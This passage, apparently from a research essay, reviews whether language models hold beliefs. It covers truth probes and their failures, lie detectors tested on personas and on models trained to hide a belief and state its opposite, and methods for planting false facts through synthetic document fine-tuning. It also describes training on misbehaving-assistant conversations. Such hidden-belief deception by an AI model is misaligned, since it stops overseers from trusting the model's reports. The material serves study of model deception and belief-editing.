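These failures are better evidence about the probes than about LLaMA. Levinstein and Herrmann tested only the last layer and two others close to it, while Burns and colleagues had found that CCS sometimes works best in the middle of a network. Levinstein and Herrmann also used simple sentences and their negations, whereas Burns and colleagues had mostly used longer prompts. Still, a method meant to detect a model's beliefs should work on negated sentences.

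### Features that coincide with truth

Levinstein and Herrmann think better data would not fully solve the problem. They compare a truth probe to a program trained to tell cows from camels on photographs where all the cows stand on grass and all the camels on sand. The program may learn to detect grass instead of cows, and will then misclassify a cow on a beach.

Many properties correlate with truth in this way. To train a probe on labels, researchers need sentences whose truth is settled, so they can't use "We are morally responsible for our choices" or "France is hexagonal". Most of the true sentences that remain are also commonly believed, easy to check online, accepted by scientists and found in textbooks. A probe that detected any of these properties would do well on the test. If some labels are wrong, it could even do better than a probe that detected truth. Azaria and Mitchell's data,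 for example, label as true the claim that humans have five senses, which is at least disputable.

CCS avoids the labels but not the problem. Let x be a statement and B(x) the claim that people commonly believe x. Any coherent assignment of probabilities satisfies

P(x and B(x)) + P(not x, or not B(x)) = 1

A probe that detected "true and commonly believed" could therefore have a consistency term of zero, just like one that detected truth. The same goes for any other feature in place of "commonly believed". Requiring the probe to obey all the laws of probability would exclude some features, but far from all.

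Whether information counts as a network's belief also depends on whether the network uses it. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who predicts share prices by reversing the forecasts of an uncle who is always wrong. These predictions are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's opinions, but they are not the uncle's beliefs, because he buys shares based on his own forecasts. Similarly, a probe can extract accurate answers from a network that does not use them itself.

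The probabilities from a CCS probe are not the model's credences either. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 give a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the probe toward extreme values, however uncertain the model is.

### How tracking truth could help to predict text

Levinstein and Herrmann leave open whether language models have beliefs. They reject Shanahan's claim that the mechanisms inside a bare model cannot be sensitive to truth, because a system can track the truth as a means to something else. An investor who cares only about profit still needs beliefs about companies to make one, and a model might likewise need to track the truth to predict text. They add that accurate beliefs don't help in every situation, and that having beliefs at all is sometimes no advantage, so they treat the question as largely empirical.

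Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, showed one way this could happen. They trained a one-layer network on data in which true statements tended to occur with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. In such data, knowing whether the statements so far are true helps predict the next one. The network first memorized individual facts, then more slowly learned to separate true statements from false ones along a line in its activations, which lowered its prediction loss. Ravfogel and colleagues found a similar pattern in ordinary language models.

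This makes it plausible that training on prediction can produce a state that tracks truth. But real text separates truth from falsehood less neatly. A careful writer who shares a common misconception will state it alongside many truths. A model predicting what she writes next may do better by tracking what careful writers assert than by tracking what is true, and a probe has trouble distinguishing these two features.

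### Four standards for a belief-like state

A year later, the same two philosophers proposed a way to judge such findings. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set four standards for an internal state to count as belief-like, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy requires the readings to be mostly right about things the model is in a position to know. A state would fail if the best probe for it did no better than chance on sentences like "Tripoli is a city in Libya".
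- Coherence requires the readings to fit together logically and not to depend on the wording. A state would fail if it marked "The cup is to the right of the dog" as true and "The dog is to the left of the cup" as false.
- Uniformity requires the same way of reading the state to work for every subject. A state would fail if the direction that means "true" for sentences about cities meant "false" for sentences about numbers.
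- Use requires the model to rely on the state, as one relies on a belief, in working out what to write. Suppose a model advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain. If researchers shifted its state for "Umbrellas keep people dry" toward "false", and neither this advice nor anything else it wrote ever changed, the state would fail.

Azaria and Mitchell trained their probes only for accuracy, and Burns and colleagues trained theirs for a form of coherence. Herrmann and Levinstein think neither accuracy nor coherence is enough without the other standards.

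They prefer to require that beliefs be accurate rather than reasonable given the training data. A model trained on falsehoods might reasonably believe them, but it is hard to say which falsehoods are reasonable to believe after reading much of the internet. True beliefs also better explain why a model succeeds. Once a method works on settled facts, researchers could use it to look for false beliefs.

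Use is the hardest standard to test. When researchers change a subject from plural to singular, they know which verb form should follow. But the effect of changing a belief depends on the model's goals, because liars and honest speakers both need true beliefs but use them to say different things.

Of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions, uniformity least resembles a traditional condition on belief, and they admit that they include it partly for our convenience. A model could track truth differently for each subject and still, in some sense, have beliefs, but we would need a separate method for each subject to read them.

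The four standards together rule out much more than any one of them, but perhaps not every alternative to truth. A state that tracked what careful writers assert would be accurate on settled facts, fairly coherent and the same across subjects, and the model would certainly use it. To rule it out, researchers need sentences for which what careful writers assert differs from what is true, such as widespread misconceptions that the model itself gets right.

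### Directions for truth

The strongest early evidence for a belief-like state came from Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), which reported that sufficiently large models represent the truth of simple statements along a direction in their activations. They found this direction by subtracting the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones. This simple method identified the direction better than other linear probes did.

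Marks and Tegmark also tested whether models use the truth direction. As Herrmann and Levinstein describe the experiment, a model had to classify a statement such as "Paris is in France" as true or false, while Marks and Tegmark altered its activations along this direction and measured how the probabilities of "True" and "False" changed. The results were causal evidence that models use the direction when they classify statements. They do not show that models also use it for other purposes, such as planning a lorry's route from Rwanda to Burundi.

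There is some evidence that a single fact inside a model can guide more than one kind of answer. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes an experiment in which Meng and colleagues edited a middle layer of the model GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But when later researchers prompted it with "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower", so the edited state was not very coherent.

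Marks and Tegmark found that the truth direction for positive statements about cities differed from the one for negated statements. Herrmann and Levinstein count this as weak evidence against uniformity. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) suggests that how well a probe generalizes depends heavily on the layer. The paper scores probes by how often they rank a true statement above a false one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the false statement is always ranked higher. From the fourth layer on, probes trained on simple facts were nearly perfect on other simple facts. On negated facts, the same probes scored close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 but worked in the middle layers.

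A possible explanation is that the early layers encode the association between "Paris" and "France" but have not yet combined it with "not". If so, a probe of these layers detects only that association, and detecting whether the whole statement is true requires a probe of later layers. This can't explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, because they probed layers near the end of the network. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) offers another hypothesis, that success on negated sentences depends more on the model than on the probe. This might explain their results, since the model they used, LLaMA 30b, was not very capable by later standards.

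### Conversations, personas and lies

Most of these experiments used single sentences, but the interesting cases for belief are conversations. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) found that probes trained on single statements worked quite well on short conversations that ended with a lie, but less well when the lie came earlier. Adding a fixed closing phrase about truth and lies in the conversation improved the results significantly. This suggests that the information is often there but that a probe has to be applied at the right point in the text to detect it.

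A long conversation can also change what the probe finds. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* reports tests of Google's Gemma 3 27B. With an empty prompt, the model answered 99.0% of general factual questions correctly. After a conversation about consciousness, it answered 95.0% of them correctly, but its accuracy on questions about consciousness fell from 86.4% to 36.4%. After a conversation about chakras, its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to 0%.

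The researchers had found a direction that separates factual from non-factual answers, using both an empty prompt and an "opposite day" prompt under which the model gave mostly wrong answers. Because it works under both prompts, this direction can't simply track which answer the model is about to give. Even so, factual and non-factual answers swapped positions along it during the conversation about consciousness.

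The model may have changed its mind about consciousness for the length of the conversation, or the direction may represent what is true according to the conversation, with the model having no opinion of its own apart from that. Herrmann and Levinstein don't settle how stable a model's beliefs must be over time, though they suggest that new information in a conversation should not generally dislodge them. The high scores on general questions suggest that the model would keep a belief about Burundi through most conversations.

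Personas raise the same difficulty. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected 8,916 answers from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed to flag the false answers. The failures were worst when the true and false answers came from the same persona. If the false answers all come from the conspiracy theorist and the true ones from the assistant, a probe can succeed by detecting the persona.

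Sturgeon and colleagues found that convincing historical roles left a model's representations of truth largely intact, so these failures don't show that the model loses track of the truth when it plays a character. Von Klinski and colleagues attribute the failures to the probes' training data, in which truth correlates with other features. Levinstein and Herrmann made a similar argument in 2023.

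It would help to test probes on models whose beliefs researchers already know. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) used 13 models trained to hide a belief and say the opposite. The models stated the belief in their written reasoning and relied on it in other tasks, which is evidence that they held it. Cooney compared two probes with a detector based on the probabilities of the model's words and with a judge that read the written reasoning.

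In tests on 31 ordinary models with 2 billion to 1 trillion weights, all four detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the models to lie. On the 13 trained models, the probes and the probability-based detector did much worse. The judge averaged 82% across lies and honest answers, but it had an advantage because Cooney had selected models whose beliefs showed up in their reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

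### How models score on the four standards

The table gives a rough score for the evidence up to September 2026.

| Standard | Evidence for | Evidence against | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Probes classify simple facts well, even on new topics | Many probes fail on personas and hidden beliefs | Mostly met for plain statements |
| Coherence | In middle layers, probes trained on simple facts also work on negated ones | Early layers reverse negated facts, and an edited fact may hold in only one direction | Partly met |
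| Uniformity | Probes carry over to new topics and some short conversations | The truth direction can reverse during a conversation | Partly met, mainly outside long conversations |
| Use | Changing the truth direction changes true/false judgements | Few experiments test its effect on other tasks | Met for a narrow range of tasks |

For a representationalist, this is decent evidence that models have belief-like states about simple facts when they process plain statements. It is much weaker evidence about what a model believes while it plays a character or tries to deceive someone. A failed probe is also weak evidence that a model lacks a belief, because researchers may be looking for a slightly wrong feature, as they first did with Othello-GPT.

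Probes trained on ordinary facts can't easily distinguish what a model believes from what most people say, since the two usually agree. Researchers can make the two differ by planting a false claim in a model. Dispositionalists and interpretationists would rather measure how well a model's choices fit together.

### From the concept of war to the belief that there is a war

A truth probe can show at most whether a particular sentence registers as true. Chalmers proposes a larger project, propositional interpretability, to explain a system in terms of its propositional attitudes. These are attitudes toward a proposition, such as believing, desiring or supposing that it is raining.

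Much current research finds concepts rather than beliefs. One popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. In a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, the list had 34 million entries, with only about 100 active at a time. Just under half of the entries seemed to have a recognizable meaning. One was active when a text or picture was about the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model kept writing about the bridge.

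If researchers find that such an entry for "war" is active, the model might be judging that there is a war, judging that there is none, or supposing there is one for the sake of a story. It might also have war as a goal. The concept is active in all of these cases, so to tell them apart, researchers need to know which proposition the concept is part of and what attitude the model has toward that proposition. Chalmers thinks this matters a great deal for safety, because a system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that wants a war.

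Researchers have made some progress from detecting concepts to detecting propositions. Feng and colleagues (2024), whose work Chalmers describes, trained one probe to detect names, another to detect countries, and a third to detect which name the model had bound to which country. Together, the probes could recover propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy" from a text about several people. But this method only works for kinds of propositions that researchers have chosen in advance, and it doesn't show what attitude the model has toward them.

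Chalmers's long-term aim is a thought log, a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes. His example is a chess program. The log lists its goal of winning, its judgement with a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, its goal of making that move, and the move itself. For a model writing Felix's line, a log might read:

- Goal: Felix names the wrong country.
- Judgement (credence 0.98): Burundi is south of Rwanda.
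- Judgement (credence 0.97): Uganda is not south of Rwanda.
- Action: write "Uganda".

An ideal log would also record which attitudes led to which others, and what mechanism in the network was responsible for each.

No log could list all of a system's attitudes, because anyone who believes that Burundi is south of Rwanda arguably also believes that Burundi is south of Rwanda or the moon is made of cheese, and so on without end. Chalmers therefore suggests recording mainly the attitudes that are active at the time. In a network, these are in the activations, while standing beliefs, like those a person has while asleep, are in the weights. A truth probe reads activations, so it detects a judgement the model makes as it processes a sentence. To attribute a standing belief, researchers would need to find the same judgement across many prompts.

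Chalmers points out that the written reasoning many models now produce is often wrong about why a model gave its answer and is likely to leave out important attitudes. This limits its use as a thought log, even though it already consists of propositions and sometimes includes goals. Probes are harder to train for goals than for beliefs, because researchers have sentences they know to be true or false but no comparable list of goals they know a model to have.

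Chalmers also wants the project to be useful to people who doubt that models have minds, so he proposes generalized attitudes, which don't require a mind. A thermostat, for instance, represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of reaching 70. A log of such attitudes could help predict what a model will do, whether or not its judgements are beliefs in the full sense.

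## False facts planted by training

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted 24 false facts in language models to see whether the models would treat them like true facts they had learned. One was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450 °F (232 °C). The usual temperature is 350 °F (177 °C).

Slocum and colleagues think that control over a model's factual beliefs could help with AI safety, but only if the model does more than repeat what it was taught. They therefore measure "belief depth", the degree to which a planted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. It has three parts:

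- Generality: the model uses the fact in tasks and reasoning that are only indirectly related to it.
- Robustness: the model keeps to the fact when someone tells it to reconsider or argues against it.
- Internal likeness: the model's activations for the planted claim resemble its activations for true statements.

### Four classes of false fact

Slocum and colleagues sorted their facts by how hard they expected each to be to plant.

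| Class | Number of facts | Example | What it conflicts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
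| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Basic science or history |

The egregious class is very mixed, since it includes both the cake fact and the claim that Western intelligence agencies faked the Berlin Wall. The original model's probabilities predicted success in planting a fact better than its plausibility ratings did. The probability it gave the false answer in a two-option question explained nearly 60% of the variation in success between facts on most tests.

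### Three ways to plant a fact

For each fact, Slocum and colleagues wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true. In the description about cakes, bakers also use frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla extract. They then tried three methods of planting the description in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B model.

The simplest method was prompting, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. Another model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, wrote 20 system prompts (instructions that come before the conversation) and made them as convincing as it could. Slocum and colleagues used the most effective one.

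Direct editing changes a few weights. Slocum and colleagues used AlphaEdit, which looks for a layer that holds the existing fact and alters it so that the activations for a subject lead to a new answer. For example, an edit would change the completion of "The optimal temperature for cake baking is" from 350 °F to 450 °F. The method limits the change to directions that should leave a large sample of other facts unchanged. Because AlphaEdit works on short sentences, the researchers had to break each description into many separate edits.

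The third method was synthetic document fine-tuning, which builds on earlier work by Wang and colleagues:

1. A language model lists kinds of document, such as news articles and textbook chapters, and then ideas for particular documents of each kind.
2. It writes the documents, all of which support the planted fact, and then criticizes and revises them.
3. Researchers put a short marker at the start of each document and add an equal number of ordinary web pages.
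4. They train the model to predict the next token throughout this text, except in the marker.

Most experiments planted one fact per model, using 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each and 40,000 web pages. The marker and the web pages help stop the model from bringing up the fact when it isn't relevant. One model that had learned a false claim about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, mentioned the drug when asked about careers in healthcare policy.

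Models usually adopted a planted fact after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, though more documents continued to help with the egregious ones. A model trained on 40,000 paraphrases of the description did about as well on direct questions as one trained on varied documents, but it applied the fact much less in other tasks. Replacing the invented experts in the documents with well-known people and institutions made no difference, so the credibility of a source did not seem to affect the models as it would a careful reader.

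### The cake fact in the tests

To test generality, Slocum and colleagues gave the models three kinds of task that didn't mention the planted fact. For the cake fact, these included writing code for a smart oven, describing temperature-related safety rules for a commercial bakery, and making a rough estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The estimate depends on baking temperature because hotter ovens wear out sooner.

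They tested robustness in three ways. First, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer according to what it actually believed. Second, they showed it a text that assumed the planted fact, and asked it what was false in the text. Third, they had another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, argue against the fact over four turns. Claude 4 Sonnet also judged whether each answer fitted the planted fact or the true one, and they left ambiguous answers out of the scores.

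| Method | Tasks and estimates | Doubt, criticism and debate | Egregious facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Usually uses the planted fact | Often drops it | Uses it less, and drops it under pressure |
| Direct editing | Mostly fails to use it | Fails | Fails |
| Synthetic documents | Usually uses the planted fact | Usually keeps it | Uses it less, and often rejects it when criticizing a text |

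In one of the maintenance estimates, a model trained on synthetic documents used an oven temperature of 450 °F in its reasoning. The documents were all in English, but the models gave answers that matched the planted false facts just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

The results for events after the knowledge cutoff are weaker evidence about the methods. Slocum and colleagues chose surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, so the original model often favored the false version even before training planted it.

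It is also unclear how much the models inferred beyond their training documents. One model was trained on the false claim that financial traders unconsciously prefer prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. When asked how to redesign a finance degree, it cited an invented researcher and an invented hedge fund whose predictions had improved by 23%. Both came from the description of the false world, so the model applied what it had learned to a new task but didn't necessarily infer anything new. The maintenance estimate is a better test of inference if none of the 40,000 documents discussed how long ovens last.

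In other experiments, the effects of training generalized less. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports training models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The models expressed different sentiment when asked directly about these subjects, but their behavior in later tasks didn't change. These subjects involve values as well as facts, while Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only isolated factual claims.

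### Playing along and holding on

In August 2022, voters in Kansas rejected a constitutional amendment that would have removed protections for abortion. One of the planted facts was that they approved it by 52% to 48%. A model given this claim only in its prompt first answered that the amendment had passed. When asked what was false in that answer, it replied that the amendment had been defeated, with 59% voting against it. The model had evidently retained the correct result and had been repeating the prompt's claim.

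The model trained on synthetic documents, by contrast, still said that the amendment had passed when it was told to doubt its training. When asked to find the falsehood, it raised a minor objection about when an abortion ban had taken effect and repeated the wrong result. In the debate, it defended that result by citing high turnout in rural counties, another detail from the documents.

This shows persistence, but the debate was a weak test. The opposing model argued that such a narrow win could hardly have had immediate legal effects. An amendment that wins by four points still becomes law, so someone who sincerely believed the false result would have had no reason to give it up.

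Good evidence had more effect. When a simulated web search returned a full account of the truth, the trained models became much less likely to give the planted answer. But search results supporting the falsehoods swayed the original model, which had no planted facts, to a similar extent. So the planted facts were not unusually fragile, and a believer ought to respond to a credible source. Sokol and colleagues also found conversations in which models gave up the claim that the Earth is round, so ordinary knowledge is not always robust either.

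Slocum and colleagues tested whether longer reasoning would expose the planted facts as false. They trained Qwen3-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning, on six of them and varied how long it reasoned in four ways, such as asking for up to 30 steps or telling it to think for anywhere from five seconds to a working day. None of these consistently reduced its acceptance of the planted facts in reasoning of up to about 1,200 tokens, and beyond that length it mostly repeated itself. In one answer, Qwen noted that 350 °F is common advice for cakes but still chose 450 °F. It changed its position during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training in reasoning may not have rewarded models for questioning what they take to be facts.

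The best evidence against pretence comes from situations where a false answer would cause real harm. Slocum and colleagues told a model that had not been trained on the planted facts to pretend they were true. It usually did so in ordinary conversation, but was much less willing when the pretence could hurt someone. In these situations, models trained on documents containing the planted facts continued to assert subtle falsehoods and false reports of recent events much more often, as we would expect if they took the claims to be true.

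Prompting may produce something in between. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model on a few hundred documents per fact, each preceded by a prompt that states the fact. This made the facts more convincing to the model than an ordinary prompt did, but the model still gave them up when a user kept pushing back.

### Planted facts in the activations

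Slocum and colleagues first trained a standard truth probe on 200 ordinary true and false statements. They counted a planted fact as accepted only if the probe classified the planted answer as true and the correct answer as false. Prompted models and models trained on documents usually passed this test, except on the most egregious facts.

The result for prompted models should make us cautious about the probe. These models often dropped the claim as soon as someone questioned it, so the probe was probably detecting what counted as true in that conversation. Telling the models to doubt what they had learned lowered the probe's readings more for prompted models than for models trained on documents.

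In a harder test, they planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts they had not planted. They trained each probe to separate true from false answers on 59 of these subjects, then tested it on the remaining one. If the planted falsehoods differed from truths in some consistent way, such a probe should detect the difference.

It did find a difference for most of them. The exceptions were facts in the two most plausible classes that had been planted with synthetic documents. All five false events after the knowledge cutoff passed as true, as did three of the five before it.

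A difference in the activations does not show that the model disbelieves a claim. Some features this probe relied on were about hypothetical scenarios, and others were about whether something is normal or conventional. The synthetic documents also used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web pages did. The probe may therefore have detected how the documents were written, just as a person could recognize that a memory came from a tabloid without doubting it.

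Planted facts also intrude on other subjects more than ordinary knowledge does. Most people who know how hot an oven should be don't think about it while reading about something else. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training on the cake documents and similar sets biases a model's representations toward the planted information. Using fewer documents or adding more unrelated text reduced this bias but also affected how well the model accepted the falsehood.

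### What else should change?

To judge whether a model has fully accepted a false fact, we need to know what else it should now believe. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that this is often unclear. Suppose a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. It could conclude that both are American, both are Canadian, or both come from some third country, and the new fact is consistent with all three. Similarly, if it learns that the moon is made of cheese, it is unclear whether it should also believe that the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and that NASA lied about it.

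What follows from a new fact also depends on what the model already believed. Two rational people with different background beliefs can draw different conclusions from the same evidence, so a model that draws an odd conclusion has not necessarily reasoned badly.

Slocum and colleagues avoid some of these problems by planting a whole description. If the planted fact is that gravity follows an inverse-cube law, the description can specify whether the year is still the same length. Training on it can teach the model which consequences to accept, but no description can cover them all. Under a real inverse-cube law, a slight disturbance would send a planet spiralling into the sun or away from it, so a model that accepted the law and all its consequences would have to explain why the Earth still orbits the sun.

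Hase and colleagues also built a small artificial world in which the right consequences are known. They trained a language model from scratch on sentences about people and places, generated so that some facts made others more likely. Someone who had studied at a school of architecture, for example, was more likely to be an architect. The probability that a person s is an architect is then

P(s is an architect) = Σ P(architect | school) × P(s attended that school)

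where the sum runs over all the schools. Suppose 70% of the architecture school's students become architects, compared with 2% at a law school. If researchers change a lawyer's school to the architecture school, and the model knows nothing else about his job, its probability that he is an architect should rise from 0.02 to 0.7. Hase and colleagues compared edited models with exact calculations of this kind and found that the models' probabilities consistently diverged from them. Changing one fact did not properly change the facts that depended on it.

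Hase and colleagues give several possible reasons. The editing method may be poor, or the model may be unable to keep its beliefs consistent. Small changes to the weights may also have little to do with revising beliefs, since training on fixed text never required the model to revise any. Or the model may simulate many speakers, so it would be unclear whose belief the edit changed. They think this last possibility is less likely to be the full explanation for models with post-training, because that training rewards truthful and consistent answers to some extent.

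### The model with two laws of gravity

The standard law of gravity and the planted one differ only in an exponent:

F = Gm₁m₂/r² (true) and F = Gm₁m₂/r³ (planted)

Doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the gravitational force between them to a quarter under the inverse-square law and to an eighth under the inverse-cube law. The model trained on the inverse-cube law used it to solve physics problems, and the law also affected the model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when asked to criticize a text that stated the law, the model correctly marked it as false.

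The gravity model must have kept enough of its original physics to reject the false law, because the wording of the request doesn't explain the result by itself. Asking a model to find what is false in a text implies that something is, and a wrong law of gravity is an obvious candidate, but the Kansas model received the same kind of request and didn't reject its planted result. Slocum and colleagues also found that, for egregious facts, models did poorly at choosing the planted description when shown the true and false ones side by side.

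People can be inconsistent in a similar way. Someone who has moved her cutlery to a different drawer may say correctly where it is and still reach for the old drawer every morning. We would normally say that she knows where the cutlery is but acts out of habit. The gravity model's inconsistency is harder to explain this way, because the model used the false law in explicit calculations, not just in something like a reflex.

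For dispositionalists, the Kansas model has most of the dispositions that make up a belief. It states the false result in several languages, applies it and defends it. The gravity model is a natural in-between case, since it reasons with the law but rejects it when examining it. On this view, whether it believes the law has no clear yes-or-no answer, just as there is none to whether a man with thinning hair is bald.

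Interpretationists would say that the Kansas model believes the amendment passed, because this predicts its answers well. They would say that the prompted model believes the amendment failed and wants to follow the prompt, because this predicts its answers better. No single belief about gravity predicts what the third model does. They could attribute one belief to it when it solves problems and another when it checks texts, but this is useful only if it also predicts the model's behavior in new tasks.

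Representationalists have less evidence. The probes suggest that the model represents some planted events much like known truths, but they don't show that a single state produces both its direct answers and its behavior in other tasks. In the gravity case, researchers could look for the state behind the model's calculations and change it. If the model's criticism of the text stayed the same, the two tasks would depend on different states, and the model might believe the true law but have learned to calculate with the false one.

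*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* replicates some of the earlier work by Wang and colleagues, and suggests that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs. This description fits the gravity model well. The Kansas model's tendencies mostly agree, so saying that it believes the amendment passed is simpler and not obviously misleading.

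## Documents that warn that their own claims are false

The Kansas model learned a false election result from documents that all presented it as fact, so accepting it could have been a reasonable response to a lot of new testimony. A more revealing test is to train a model on documents that state a claim and also warn that it is false. If the model has an epistemology, meaning a way to tell what is true from what is merely said, it should learn that the claim has been made and that it is false.

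### Warnings that make almost no difference

Slocum and colleagues had already noticed that a disclaimer at the start of each document did little to stop models from accepting its claims (as noted by Penman, 2026, in *Epistemic Goggles*). In *Negation Neglect* (May 2026), Mayne, McKinney and colleagues tested much stronger warnings. They made up six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on Python programming. For each claim, they generated synthetic documents that treated it as true, then added several sentences before and after each document saying that the story was false and that nobody should believe it.

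The researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B, a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for each claim. They then asked each copy 50 questions, some of which tested whether it would stick to the claim when challenged. The belief rate is the share of answers that treated the claim as true.

| What the model received | Average belief rate |
|---|---|
| No documents | 2.5% |
| Documents with warnings, in its prompt | 15.3% |
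| Training on documents with warnings and the true version of events | 39.9% |
| Training on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Training on documents without warnings | 92.4% |

Training on documents that warned that a claim was false was almost as effective as training on documents without the warning. Putting a warning immediately before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim didn't help. Mayne and colleagues found the same effect in every model they tested, including GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5.

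Other kinds of qualification did no better. Mayne and colleagues tested four on a smaller Qwen model, including labels that called the story fiction and statements that it had a 3% probability of being true. In every case, the belief rate rose from 12% to more than 97%.

Two changes did reduce belief. When the documents also gave the true version of events, for example that Noah Lyles won the race, the belief rate fell to 39.9%, perhaps because the model then had a competing answer to learn. For two of the claims, Mayne and colleagues wrote new documents that called the claim a myth and put the denial in the same sentence as the claim, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold". Training on these documents produced belief rates of 0% and 7%.

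Penman found similar results with Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. After training on documents with warnings, the model identified the planted content as fictional in only about 9% of its answers. For the Sheeran claim, the figure was 22%, the same as after training without warnings.

The effect also extends to behavior. Mayne and colleagues trained another model on conversations in which an assistant behaved badly, each with a warning against behaving that way. This model misbehaved about as often as one trained on such conversations without warnings, although the researchers did not see this in every model.

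### Why training loses the warning

A model lowers its loss on the body of a Sheeran document by making words like "Sheeran" and "gold" more probable where they appear. It could learn to raise these probabilities only when a warning is present, or it could learn the story in a way that also affects its answers to ordinary questions. Training on these documents doesn't favour either option, because none of them contains an ordinary question about the race followed by the correct answer.

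Mayne and colleagues trained a model on documents that claimed Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015 and repeatedly warned that this was false. They also trained it on answers to 150 questions. The answers either denied the eruption or didn't mention it. The model learned to predict the documents but continued to deny the eruption. Its loss on new documents of the same type fell from 2.00 to 1.12, the same value as when it was trained without the answers. When the researchers then trained it further on the documents alone, it soon began to say that the eruption had happened.

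So a model can learn the documents without accepting the claim, and still predict them just as well. Mayne and colleagues conclude that training is biased toward solutions in which the model accepts the claim, but they don't explain the source of this bias. Penman suggests that the many tokens in the document may outweigh the few in the warning. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that warnings around every relevant sentence made no difference, since these add many tokens.

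In a short experiment that they left out of the paper, Mayne and colleagues put a paragraph describing the claim into the user's message and trained the model only on the document that followed. The model didn't come to believe the claim at all. A plausible explanation is that the claim was already available in the message, so training didn't have to store it in the weights.

Penman also shows that a model can store a claim along with its status as fiction. The method, called Goggles, uses small networks that alter the weight changes a document produces during training. Penman first trained these networks to make a model answer like a copy that had been told the material was fictional. When a model was then trained through the networks on documents that were new to them and carried no warnings, it called the planted content fictional about 91% of the time.

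In another version, the model learned that the documents were test material from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. It mentioned this mainly when asked whether the story was real, and never in answer to neutral questions. This is similar to how a person remembers where a rumour came from and brings it up when it matters. Penman decided which documents to treat as fictional, so the experiment shows that a model can keep track of whether a claim is fictional, but not that it can work this out for itself.

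### Association and assertion

One might conclude that a model stores associations during training but can track what a text asserts when it reads that text in a prompt. On this view, the model trained on the Sheeran documents learned only to associate his name with "gold medal", and the warnings did nothing to weaken that association.

Models mostly learned the denial correctly from "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold". If they were only associating the name with the medal, this sentence should have had much the same effect as the claim labelled false, since it contains both. A difference in evidence can't explain the result either, because "The following is false: Sheeran won" and "Sheeran did not win" give a reader the same information. Training seems to preserve the content of single sentences, including the word "not", but to lose comments in one sentence on whether another is true.

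Some association between a subject and a denied claim remains even when the denial is in the same sentence. The 7% belief rate came from documents stating that Brennan Holloway, an invented man, is not a dentist. The model denied he was one in answers to open questions, but it still wrote "dentist" when it had to fill in a blank. When Mayne and colleagues stopped training the model to predict words related to dentistry, the rate fell to 1.6%.

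The claim about reading in context is also too simple. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* that recent models gave the same answer to a question and its negation in 37% to 71% of cases. For example, a model asked what is not the capital of Spain may answer "Madrid". Yoon and colleagues attribute this to models handling "not" by suppressing the original answer rather than using it to work out what to exclude. If the suppression is too weak, the model still gives the original answer.

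A model's ability to read negation may also depend on its post-training. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested truth probes on base models and on the assistants made from them. In two base models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, a probe trained on simple statements labelled true negated statements as false and false ones as true. It had learned to detect whether a city and a country belong together, regardless of "not". When a base model misread negation in its answers, post-training corrected the error.

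Mayne and colleagues tested models that had already been post-trained. The low belief rate for documents in the prompt may therefore partly reflect what these models had learned about following a user's text, rather than a general difference between reading documents and training on them. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* supports this, since the more facts the researchers used in training, the more the model believed new facts that appeared only in its prompt.

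### How fine-tuning differs from ordinary training

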